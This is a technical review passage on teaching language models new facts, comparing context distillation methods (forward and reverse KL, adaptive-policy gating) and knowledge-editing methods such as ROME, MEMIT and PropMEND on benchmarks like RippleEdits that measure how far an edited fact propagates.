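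The gradient of the loss has this property. A model computes a score, or logit, for each token and then turns the scores into probabilities. If $q_a$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $p_a$ is the student's, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the student's logit for $a$ is

$$p_a - q_a$$

The training signal is zero wherever the two models agree. Padmanabhan and colleagues examined which tokens in their continuations became more likely when GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, had the definition in its prompt. The largest changes were usually on words that also occurred in the definition. The probabilities of most other words hardly changed, with exceptions such as "Dhaka", which a reader could guess from a definition that mentioned Bangladesh. Words like "Dhaka" add inferences to the training signal that the definition never states.

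Ordinary fine-tuning replaces $q_a$ with 1 for the token that comes next in the text and with 0 for every other token. If both models give "kept" a probability of 2%, fine-tuning on the sentence about savings raises the logit for "kept" with a gradient of −0.98, while distillation gives it a gradient of 0. Fine-tuning on "Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S." likewise pushes the probability of every word in that sentence toward 1, including "was".

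The difference is smaller when the fine-tuning text consists of the teacher's own answers. If the teacher samples each token from its distribution, the fine-tuning gradient at each position is $p_a - q_a$ on average, but individual samples are noisy. Where both models are evenly split between two words, each sample pushes the student toward one of them with a gradient of 0.5, and these pushes cancel out only over many samples. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* that these needless pushes make fine-tuning slower and cause more forgetting.

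### Choosing the texts

If none of the continuations about Jacobson involves money, the student gets no direct training on dollars. Questions give more control over which topics are covered than free continuations do, and they have become the usual choice. In the standard procedure, as *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model writes questions about a document, the teacher answers them with the document in its prompt, and the student trains on the answers without the document, using either forward KL or the ordinary next-token loss.

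Kujanpää and colleagues tested this approach on passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. For each source, they used about 200 documents and 1,000 test questions. The model being trained wrote about 30,000 questions from the documents, without access to the test questions, and answered them with the relevant document in its prompt. The student was the same model with a LoRA correction of rank 512 or 1,024, far larger than usual. The table gives the share of test questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, averaged across the four sources. In the retrieval settings, a search system put the seven most relevant documents in the prompt.

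| Setting | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training, no documents | 35.6% |
| Next-token training on the documents | 46.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own answers | 80.7% |
| Distillation | 88.4% |
| Retrieval without training | 89.2% |
| Distillation and retrieval | 90.0% |

Distillation did almost as well as retrieval, even though the student couldn't consult the documents. Most of its improvement over training on the raw documents came from turning them into questions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers gained 34 points, and matching the teacher's full distributions added another 8. A Llama model graded the answers, and judging by a manual check, about 2% of its grades were clearly wrong.

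Full distributions also make it possible to train on more varied text. Kujanpää and colleagues sampled the training answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common and introduces some errors. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce those errors, while distillation uses them only as context for the teacher's next prediction, which still shows how a model with the document would continue. Switching from lower-temperature to high-temperature answers raised the average score from 87.3% to 88.4% with distillation but lowered it from 80.7% to 78.3% with fine-tuning. The researchers also flattened both models' distributions before comparing them, which turns probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% into about 68%, 16% and 16% and gives more weight to less likely words. Without this step, distillation scored 86.8%.

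A stronger teacher didn't help much. When Llama-3-70B wrote the answers and supplied the distributions, the 8-billion-parameter student averaged 87.8%, slightly less than when it learned from itself. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost almost 4 points with a 72-billion-parameter teacher. Kujanpää and colleagues suspect that a student taught by a different model spends part of its training imitating that model's style. The exception was a 3-billion-parameter model, which gained about 2 points when a larger model wrote the answers.

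### Giving the teacher the answer

A teacher with a long article in its prompt can overlook or misread the relevant detail, and the student then learns the mistake. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore gave the teacher an article and a worked answer to the question, and asked it to respond in its own words. The articles on the disasters of 2025 came to about 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers.

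The student got every detail right on 89% of test questions when the teacher's prompt contained both the article and an answer from a stronger model. It scored 75% with the article alone and lower still with the answer alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers, the method distillation was meant to improve on, reached 80%, so distillation did better only when the prompt contained both.

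This doesn't contradict Kujanpää and colleagues, whose teacher saw only the text. Shenfeld and colleagues used answers written by the student for training throughout their comparison, so they didn't test how much a worked answer helps when the teacher writes the training text. They also set the teacher's weights to a moving average of the student's, because a frozen teacher gave weaker results.

On a set of chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues' method did worse than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters, because that model used its prompt too poorly to be a good teacher. The method did 4 points better than fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters and 7 points better at 14 billion.

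Yan and colleagues trained the teacher as well as the student. They rewarded the teacher according to how well a student answered questions after being distilled from the teacher's answers, and they separately trained the student to make better use of what distillation had put in its weights. With only 270 training documents, alternating between the two raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score by 14.6 points on new questions from familiar datasets and by 17.5 points on other datasets. Training only the student raised the score by about 11 points on both, so the model may not use some of what standard distillation writes into its weights when it answers. However, the reward also penalized answers that the model failed to finish, so part of the gain may reflect better answering habits.

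### The direction of the divergence

The objective above uses forward KL, which weights the log ratios by the teacher's probabilities rather than the student's. Forward and reverse KL are both minimized when the two models fully agree, but the student can learn a new fact at very different speeds depending on which one is used.

Suppose that only three tokens can follow "Adam Jacobson was born in". The teacher has read that he was born in the U.S., while the student considers that very unlikely:

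| Next token | Teacher | Student | Gradient, forward KL | Gradient, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the U.S. | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.89 | −0.067 |
| Canada | 0.05 | 0.50 | +0.45 | +0.039 |
| Britain | 0.05 | 0.49 | +0.44 | +0.028 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so both losses make "the U.S." more likely, but forward KL pushes about 13 times as hard. The forward gradient is just $0.01 - 0.90$. For reverse KL, write the divergence as

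$$R = \sum_b p_b \log\frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

Changing the logit of token $a$ changes every probability, at the rate $p_b(1 - p_a)$ for $b = a$ and $-p_b p_a$ for every other token. Applying these rates to $R$ gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial z_a} = p_a\left[\log\frac{p_a}{q_a} - R\right]$$

In the example, $R$ is 2.22 and the log ratio for "the U.S." is −4.50. The bracket is therefore −6.72, a strong correction, but the formula multiplies it by the student's probability of 0.01. As that probability shrinks, the bracket's magnitude grows only logarithmically. If the student gave "the U.S." a probability of 0.0001 and split the rest evenly, the forward gradient would be −0.90 and the reverse gradient about −0.001.

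New facts often consist of tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so reverse KL is weakest where the student has the most to learn. Researchers use it anyway because it is well suited to training on text that the student generates. It measures how much less likely that text is under the teacher than under the student, and minimizing it discourages the student from generating text that the teacher would be unlikely to produce. This works well when the student can already produce good answers some of the time.

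### A test with random codes

Off-policy training usually comes with forward KL and on-policy training with reverse KL, so comparing the two recipes can't show whether the training text or the divergence causes a difference in results. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (November 2026) tests all four combinations on facts that no student could guess.

The teacher's document lists 64 keys and a random code for each. The student, a copy of the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, has to reproduce the codes without the document. The researchers varied the code length from 2 to 128 symbols and the alphabet size from 2 to 62. A larger alphabet makes each symbol harder to guess, and a longer code requires more correct symbols in a row. Every student trained for 400 steps.

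Reverse KL did badly with either kind of text. On eight-digit codes, both students trained with forward KL reached their best scores within 100 steps, while both trained with reverse KL were still improving at the end. As the alphabet grew at a fixed length, forward KL kept working but reverse KL increasingly failed, as expected from the formula for its gradient.

With forward KL, students that trained on the teacher's text learned codes of every length almost perfectly, but those that trained on their own text failed on codes of more than a few dozen tokens. A student that trains on its own text gets little practice with later tokens until it has learned the earlier ones. If the code is ABCD and the student begins its answer with X, the rest of the answer teaches it what to write after X, which doesn't help it continue from A, AB or ABC. The teacher's text contains A, AB and ABC from the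 start, so the student can learn all the positions together.

This can be slow. A student that guesses digits at random gets the first three right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it rarely gets useful training on the fourth. Once it has learned the first digit, the rate rises to about one in 100.

Longer codes are also less likely overall, so the researchers compared settings in which the untrained model assigned the complete codes about the same low probability. On-policy training with forward KL succeeded with 23-token codes and collapsed with 64-token codes. It recovered at 64 tokens when the individual tokens were easier to guess. Length is therefore a problem in itself, but the length at which it becomes one depends on how surprising each token is.

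In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on length with made-up facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour". They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight facts for each answer length (4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens). Off-policy training taught answers of all lengths quickly, but on-policy training taught the 4-token answers first and the longer ones progressively later, and the 32-token answers still lagged behind after 200 passes through the data.

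On-policy training eventually taught many of these facts, although Hao and colleagues used reverse KL for it by default. The main weakness of on-policy training with new facts therefore seems to be that it is slow. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* makes the same point about reverse KL, whose best possible solution is the same as that of forward KL. Hao and colleagues also found that on-policy training worked better on math problems that the student already solved more than 60% of the time. Off-policy training worked far better on problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts.

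### Letting the teacher step in

On-policy training prepares a student for the texts it will actually write, including its own mistakes. To keep this benefit, *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* proposes a method of the same name, APD, that uses the teacher's text and forward KL mainly at the tokens where the student lacks information. At each token, APD computes the forward divergence $\kappa_t$ between teacher and student and turns it into a number between 0 and 1, called the gate:

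$$g_t = 1 - e^{-\kappa_t/\tau}$$

The setting $\tau$ determines how much disagreement opens the gate. The next token then comes from a mixture that gives the teacher weight $g_t$ and the student weight $1 - g_t$. The loss at that token applies these two weights to forward and reverse KL.

In the Jacobson birthplace example, $\kappa_t$ is 3.82. With $\tau = 3$, the gate is 0.72, and the chance that the training text continues with "the U.S." rises from 1% to about 65%. The gradient on that token is about −0.66, much closer to the forward KL gradient than to the reverse KL gradient. When the models almost agree on a word, with a divergence of 0.01, the gate is only 0.003, so the student generates nearly what it would on its own. As the student learns the fact, the divergence shrinks and the gate falls toward zero.

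The researchers tested APD on 20 computer science papers from a dataset called QASPER and 20 biomedical articles from BioASQ, and trained a separate model on each document. Each model learned from about 600 to 1,300 questions that the teacher had answered with the document in its prompt. It then answered about 100 new questions without the document. The QASPER score measures the overlap in words with the correct answer. For BioASQ, the model lists up to five candidates, and it scores 1 if the first is right, 1/2 if the second is the first right one, and so on. Both scores are averages, here multiplied by 100:

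| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, QASPER | Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | Qwen3-8B, QASPER | Qwen3-8B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no document | 14.8 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| On-policy, reverse KL | 39.0 | 32.4 | 30.2 | 27.6 |
| Off-policy, forward KL | 44.2 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 48.5 | 44.6 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Off-policy, forward KL, new answers at every step | 51.5 | 46.4 | 43.0 | 41.3 |
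| APD | 55.8 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| Document in the prompt | 76.4 | 74.8 | 70.1 | 71.3 |

APD did best among the trained models, but it recovered only about half to two thirds of the improvement from putting the document in the prompt. Kujanpää and colleagues got much closer to the results of prompting, but they used different documents, questions and scoring, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

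The Llama results also show that training on full distributions is not always better. When the teacher wrote its answers once, before training, plain fine-tuning on them beat distillation with forward KL. When the teacher instead wrote new answers at every training step, distillation did better than fine-tuning, whose results barely changed. Kujanpää and colleagues used varied, high-temperature answers from the outset, which may be one reason distillation did so well in their tests.

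In further tests with Llama on BioASQ, the choice of divergence mattered more than the choice of text. With reverse KL, scores stayed between 30.9 and 32.4 whether the text came from the student, the teacher or the mixture. Switching from reverse to forward KL on the student's own text raised the score from 32.4 to 45.0. Switching from the student's text to the teacher's then added only 1.4 points. The student can probably reach the answers in these documents from its own text more easily than it could reach long random codes.

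On-policy distillation did poorly in these tests mostly because of reverse KL, and on-policy text with forward KL even beat a fixed set of teacher answers. This helps reconcile *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* with Shenfeld and colleagues, who favor on-policy training. They derived their method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice, and they gave the teacher worked answers. They also compared on-policy with off-policy distillation from the same teacher on choosing the right software tool, not on learning facts.

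The gate also indicates how few tokens carry a document's information. With $\tau = 3$, it exceeded one half at only 3.8% of tokens before training, yet APD scored 46.9 on BioASQ, close to its best result of 48.6. Where the teacher intervenes matters more than how often, since a constant gate of 0.25 used several times as much of the teacher's text on average but scored only 44.5.

Hao and colleagues propose a related remedy, in which the teacher rewrites only the stretch of text where the student went wrong. This method beat on-policy and off-policy distillation in math, programming and tasks for software agents, but they didn't test it on the made-up facts.

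The advantage of APD itself is less certain than that of forward KL. All the results come from a fixed amount of training, and models wrote most of the test questions. On the 62 answerable questions that people wrote for the QASPER papers, APD scored 45.3 with Llama and fine-tuning scored 47.1, a difference well within the noise.

### What a low loss guarantees

If the loss reached zero, the student would match the teacher's probabilities at every compared token in the transfer set. Real training only makes the average loss small, and a small average can hide a failure to learn the fact. In a 100-token answer, an average divergence of 0.038 could mean tiny differences everywhere, or perfect agreement on 99 tokens and no learning on the one that names Jacobson's birthplace, where the divergence in the example was 3.82. This is a real risk because the information is concentrated in few tokens.

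The student learns the teacher's habits along with its knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed that students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text", even though they were given no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. If a teacher with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in its prompt still predicts Paris in some contexts, the student will learn to do the same.

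A student may score better after distillation without having learned what was in the prompt. Hao and colleagues distilled various prompts into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on competition math. Correct solutions in the teacher's prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but an instruction to reason briefly raised it by 17.5. They found that such instructions make the teacher's predictions more confident, which may explain the gain. Testing the student on random codes from the prompt avoids this problem, because a change of style wouldn't help it guess them.

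The objective doesn't guarantee how the student will behave outside the transfer set. One student might learn that Jacobson was born in the U.S. and use that fact to infer his native currency. Another might learn separately to write "the U.S." after questions about his birthplace and "dollars" after questions about his native currency. If both match the teacher on those questions, they have the same loss, but only the first is likely to answer correctly when asked which anthem Jacobson learned at school. Whether training produces the first or second kind of student depends on the model, the texts and how gradient descent generalizes from them.

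The same limit applies to knowledge that should stay unchanged, so Kujanpää and colleagues had to include that knowledge in the training explicitly. They mixed in an equal share of general instructions, for which the teacher saw no document and responded as the original model would. Across six subjects of a general knowledge test, the original Llama model averaged 38.3%, compared with 34.0% after plain distillation and 37.2% after distillation with the added instructions.

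Distillation can help with questions unlike those in the transfer set. The HotpotQA test questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, while each training question concerned only one. Llama-3-8B answered 53.0% of the test questions correctly before training, 68.9% after fine-tuning and 73.7% after distillation, compared with 79.5% using retrieval. Distillation trailed retrieval by about 6 points, compared with less than 1 point on questions about single passages. Because the untrained model could already answer more than half of the questions, we can't tell from these scores how often the distilled model combined two newly learned facts.

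## What counts as propagation and how it is measured

Propagation is the correct use of a new fact in answers that do not just restate it. Suppose a model has learned that Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S. Correctly answering where he was born shows recall, because the answer repeats the learned statement. Asking for his native country tests paraphrase, because the wording changes but the subject, relation and object stay the same. Answering that people in his native country pay in dollars shows propagation.

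A model can do very well on paraphrases without propagating anything. ROME's edits carried over to nearly all rephrased prompts on CounterFact, but those prompts all named the edited subject and asked for the edited object. A good test must also check that an edit doesn't change facts it should leave alone. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome changes its country but not its height, so a model shouldn't give a new answer to every question about the tower.

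*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses "ripple effect" for all the facts that a model must add, change or delete to fit an edit, and calls the number of these facts the edit's severity. An edit that moves Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the Colosseum's country, the city's language and many other facts. An edit that gives the musician Prince another sibling changes very few other facts.

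### The six criteria of RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as subjects, relations and objects. For each edit, they generated questions about facts at most two steps away from the edited subject or object. The questions fall under six criteria, which they illustrate with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe, a member of parliament, a sibling of Prince:

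| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Member of parliament |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
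| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw |

Logical generalization covers conclusions that follow from the meaning of a relation. For example, if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling, because the relation is symmetric. Location is transitive, so if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, the tower is in Italy.

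Compositionality I tests whether the model can combine the edited fact with another fact about the new object. If an edit changes $(s, r, o)$ to $(s, r, o^*)$ and the model also knows $(o^*, r', z)$, it should answer $z$ to a question that combines the two relations. For example, when asked which river flows through the Eiffel Tower's city, the edited model should answer the Tiber instead of the Seine. The question about Jacobson's native currency has the same form.

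Compositionality II questions refer to the edited subject indirectly, through another entity. For example, the model has to work out that the founder of Paisley Park Records is Prince before it can use an edit about Prince. Subject aliasing questions only replace the subject's name with another name for the same person or thing.

Preservation, which some later papers call forgetfulness, applies to relations that can have several objects. If an edit gives Prince a new brother, for example, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister. The criterion doesn't apply to an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location, because the tower can be in only one city. Relation specificity covers other facts about the subject that the edit gives no reason to change.

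Only logical generalization and the two forms of compositionality test propagation in the sense used here. Subject aliasing is close to paraphrase, and preservation and relation specificity test for damage. A method that propagates little can therefore still have a fairly high average over all six criteria. *ChainEdit* (2025) merges the two forms of compositionality into one score, while *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) leaves out logical generalization and preservation, so RippleEdits scores from different papers may not measure the same thing.

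Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of their questions by hand and found that all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical. But Wikidata is incomplete, and RippleEdits doesn't test whether an edit wrongly changes distant facts, such as the population of Poland after an edit to the capital of France.

### Longer chains and sentence completion

MQuAKE (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) consists of multi-hop questions, which require a model to chain two or more facts. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one such question might be "Who heads the government of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" The model has to get from the tower to Rome, from Rome to Italy, and from Italy to its prime minister. Rome and Italy are bridge entities, intermediate answers that the question doesn't state.

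MQuAKE's chains can be longer than the two steps in RippleEdits, but the benchmark covers fewer kinds of consequence. *ChainEdit* leaves MQuAKE out on the grounds that it mostly tests linking simple facts, not using logical rules. A chain is a useful test only if the edit changes its last answer. Asking for the currency of the tower's country would not show whether the edit had propagated, since France and Italy both use the euro.

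Entity Inferences and ECBD (Entity Cloze by Date), two tests by Onoe and colleagues, concern new entities rather than overwritten facts, so they are closer to the case of Adam Jacobson. Both use sentences with a gap. In Entity Inferences, the model chooses among several options for filling the gap, and the score is the share of correct choices. A reader could infer the right option from the entity's definition. For Jacobson, the sentence might be "As a child, Adam Jacobson saved his pocket money in ___", with "dollars" and "yen" among the options.

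ECBD takes its sentences from Wikipedia articles about entities that emerged after a certain date. There are no options to choose from. The test measures the model's perplexity on the missing words $y_1, \dots, y_n$, given the rest of the sentence up to that point:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. If the only missing word is "dollars" and its probability rises from 2% to 10%, the perplexity falls from 50 to 10, although the model would still write something else nine times out of ten. So ECBD can detect partial learning that a question marked right or wrong would miss. But real sentences contain many details that no definition would help to predict, so even a model that used the definition perfectly would still have a fairly high perplexity. Padmanabhan and colleagues used both tests for context distillation.

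### Editing and prompting in 2023

RippleEdits has 2,000 edits based on facts that were new to Wikidata in 2022 and 2023, 1,000 based on random facts and 1,000 based on facts about popular subjects. The edits based on new facts are true. For the others, Cohen and colleagues replaced the true object with a false one of the same type, so the capital of France might become London. Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions.

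They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains an auxiliary network to turn the gradient from a new fact into an edit. For comparison, they left the weights alone and stated the edit in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions about facts that the model had known beforehand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three groups of edits:

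| Model and method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 31.0 | 40.2 | 38.6 | 39.6 |
| LLaMA 7B, edit in the prompt | 62.6 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.2 |

With LLaMA, stating the edit in the prompt scored about twice as high as ROME on all four criteria. With GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, ROME did slightly better on recent facts, averaging 71.4% over the six criteria compared with 69.9% for the prompt, mainly because the prompted model did badly on compositionality I.

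After ROME edits to GPT-J, the logical generalization score was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because edits to popular subjects have more consequences.

They also read 200 wrong answers for each combination of model and method. After ROME edits, LLaMA gave the old answer in only 20.5% of these cases. In 45% it declined to answer, for example by writing "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. So the edits often disturbed the related fact without correcting it. With the edit in the prompt, 71% of the failures were refusals.

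### Later results for MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Newer editing methods have not closed the gap. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) tested AlphaEdit, which protects the keys of old facts, on 100 edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit scored 21.0% on logical generalization, 48.2% on compositionality I, zero on compositionality II and 59.7% on relation specificity. On the same four criteria, MEMIT had scored 7.0%, 45.9%, 23.7% and 24.8% on popular subjects in 2023, with GPT-J. The samples and scoring details differ, but if AlphaEdit improved on MEMIT, it was mostly in leaving other facts unchanged. *MetaKE* (2026), which refines the target values that such methods write into the weights, reports better results than AlphaEdit on every criterion except subject aliasing, where the two tied.

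Putting a retrieved fact in the prompt still works better than editing the model's weights. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compares methods on the same subjects and checks that each edit was in place. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, retrieval scored 43.8%, AlphaEdit 16.8% and ROME 14.5%. INLAY, the project's own method, scored 28.7% and beat every weight-editing method on that model. An earlier, looser comparison in the same project had suggested that weight editing beat INLAY.

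Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured propagation and damage separately with GPT-J:

| Method | Related facts updated correctly | Facts broken that should have stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |

AlphaEdit updated more related facts than the other methods, but it also broke more facts that it should have left unchanged. A test that measured only propagation would have missed this damage.

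AlphaEdit's score thus ranges from 17% to 67% on questions from the same benchmark. The groups tested different models, but they also counted different things, which affects the score.

### Answers copied from the edit

Liu and colleagues noticed that a model can answer many RippleEdits questions by repeating part of the edit. If it has learned "The siblings of Prince are Nicholas Carminowe", it can answer a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records by repeating Carminowe's name, without identifying Prince as the founder. In their test set, the wording of the edit contained a valid answer to 31.9% of all questions, including those whose answers should stay the same. Among the questions that test whether the edit took hold and spread, the share was 46%.

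The share was 100% for the compositionality II and subject aliasing criteria, 55.2% for logical generalization and 11.7% for compositionality I. Of the three criteria that test propagation, only compositionality I mostly rules out copying.

Liu and colleagues therefore scored the two groups of questions separately. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, after training it to give short answers. Continued pretraining in the table means ordinary next-token training on the sentence that states the fact:

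| Method | Answer in the edit's wording | Answer not in the edit's wording |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |
| Continued pretraining | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |

Continued pretraining scored about twice as high as the prompt on questions whose answer was in the edit. On questions that require propagation, because the answer wasn't in the edit, it scored lower than no edit. Pooling the two groups would put continued pretraining ahead of the prompt, 39% to 29%, even though the prompt did better on the questions that require propagation.

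Continued pretraining may have taught the model to answer almost any related question with the new object, which would explain its results by criterion. The model scored 89.3% on compositionality II but only 10.4% on compositionality I, slightly below the unedited model. Its accuracy on other facts about the edited subjects fell from 29.0% to 17.8%.

Automatic scoring can add a further error. A common method counts an answer as correct if a valid answer appears anywhere in the text. When Liu and colleagues searched the question and the reply together, the unedited model scored 51.1% on preservation. When another language model graded the replies, the unedited model's score was 10.4%. Some valid answers were in the questions, which name the new object to exclude it. The same problem could have inflated some of the perfect preservation scores in other papers.

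A model can also get credit without using the edited fact. Prince's sister, Tyka Nelson, is a singer and remains his sister after the edit, so "singer" is still a valid answer to the question about his sibling's profession.

### Training an editor to propagate

PropMEND, the method that did best on the questions that rule out copying, changes what MEND's auxiliary network learns to do. For one token, let $u$ be the vector entering a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient for $W$ is then the outer product $\delta u^T$, which has rank one. The auxiliary network takes $\delta$ and $u$ and returns altered vectors $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde u$, which give the edit

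$$W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\tilde u^T$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned step size. For a longer text, the method adds up these products over the tokens.

MEND trains the auxiliary network to make the edited model answer a rephrased version of the question it has just learned. PropMEND instead uses $P$ questions $q_i$ that follow from the new fact, with answers $a_i$:

$$L = -\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{W'}(a_i \mid q_i) + D_{KL}\left(p_W(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{W'}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

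The second term keeps the model's predictions on an unrelated input $x$ close to what they were before the edit, and $c$ sets the balance between the terms. Training the network requires thousands of facts with such questions, but afterward it can edit in a new fact from the statement alone.

PropMEND worked much better when it was trained on propagation questions than when it was trained on paraphrases. Liu and colleagues tested a version that edits only five layers of a Qwen model, using stories like the one about Adam Jacobson. The edited model answered 56.7% of the propagation questions correctly. When they replaced the propagation questions in PropMEND's training with paraphrases, the score fell to 10.6%, slightly above the unedited model's 8.0%.

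### Facts the model never knew

A low score can also mean that the model lacked another fact it needed. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model learns that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister. If it has never learned who Starmer's siblings are, it can't name the prime minister's siblings, however well the new fact has propagated. RippleEdits takes such links from Wikidata, and many involve obscure people and places.

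Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by dropping questions about facts that the model didn't know. For GPT-2 XL and recent edits, only 29% of the questions remained. Filtering makes each score easier to interpret, but it gives each model a different test. Liu and colleagues kept all the questions to test every method on the same ones, which is one reason their scores are so much lower.

Liu and colleagues then built Controlled RippleEdit, the dataset that contains the Jacobson story, to avoid the problem. Its stories connect invented people and companies to 189 well-known entities, such as countries, languages and historical figures. The questions use 38 relations, such as a country's currency or the year of a person's death. They selected entities and relations that a small Llama model could already answer questions about, and then trained the models a little further on them.

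With this knowledge in place, PropMEND did as well as the prompt on entities and relations that its auxiliary network had met in training. To test how far this ability extended, Liu and colleagues held back some entities and relations. The table gives the share of propagation questions that the Qwen model answered correctly:

| Method | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
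|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Continued pretraining | 12.0% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

PropMEND's score fell by almost half when either the entities or the relations were new, and to 17.7% when both were. The prompted model's score fell much less. With 30,000 training stories instead of 4,000 and an auxiliary network more than twice the size of the Qwen model, PropMEND reached 98.5% on familiar entities and relations but still only 17.8% when both were new.

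Much of what the auxiliary network learned must therefore be specific to the entities and relations in its training data. If it was trained on many stories in which a person's birthplace leads to a question about currency, it can edit the model to handle that question. Liu and colleagues held some relations out of training, including a country's main religion, and questions about those require a kind of edit that the network was never trained to make.

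### Scoring only the edits that succeed

Leaving out failed edits means that each method is scored on a different set of facts, and a method that installs only the easiest facts may look good at propagating them. Excluding failed edits still seems reasonable, since a fact that never entered the weights can't propagate.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) used MEMIT to make 100 edits to popular subjects in each of several models. In Llama 3, 44% of the edits passed the initial check, compared with 99% in Qwen2.5. On the edits that passed, Llama 3 scored 19% on logical generalization and Qwen2.5 scored 6%. If failed edits counted as wrong answers, the scores would be roughly 8% and 6%, so the results don't show that facts spread three times as well in Llama 3.

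Park and Jo also found a case in which the filter made an improvement look like a setback. They adapted MEMIT to LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Only 18% of the edits passed the check. A correction to the method raised this to 58%, but the score on logical generalization fell from 33% to 14%. When they compared the two versions only on facts that both had installed, both scored 33%. The overall score had fallen because the correction let harder facts into the sample. This comparison covers only nine facts, so it can't rule out a small effect.

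Results for the same method and benchmark can differ widely. Park and Jo report that models edited with MEMIT answered every subject aliasing question correctly after successful edits, while *SUIT* reports 13.1% for MEMIT on this criterion. The choice of model and the treatment of failed edits could both contribute. Such differences would be easier to trace if papers reported the share of successful edits beside every propagation score and compared methods on the facts that all of them installed.

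### When editing beats the prompt

A model whose weights have been edited to add a fact can score higher than the same model with the fact in its prompt, although researchers often treat the in-prompt score as the best that a weight-changing method could achieve. On familiar entities and relations in Controlled RippleEdit, Llama-3.2-1B scored 76.7% after a PropMEND edit and 38.1% with the fact in the prompt.

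Small models can be poor at using their prompts. On RippleEdits, the same model answered only 36.7% of the questions correctly when the prompt stated both the fact and the answer. PropMEND's auxiliary network had also trained on thousands of similar questions, while the prompted model had not been trained to combine a stated fact with its own knowledge. A fairer test of prompting would include that training. When both the entities and the relations were new, prompting again scored higher than PropMEND, 31.7% to 18.3%.

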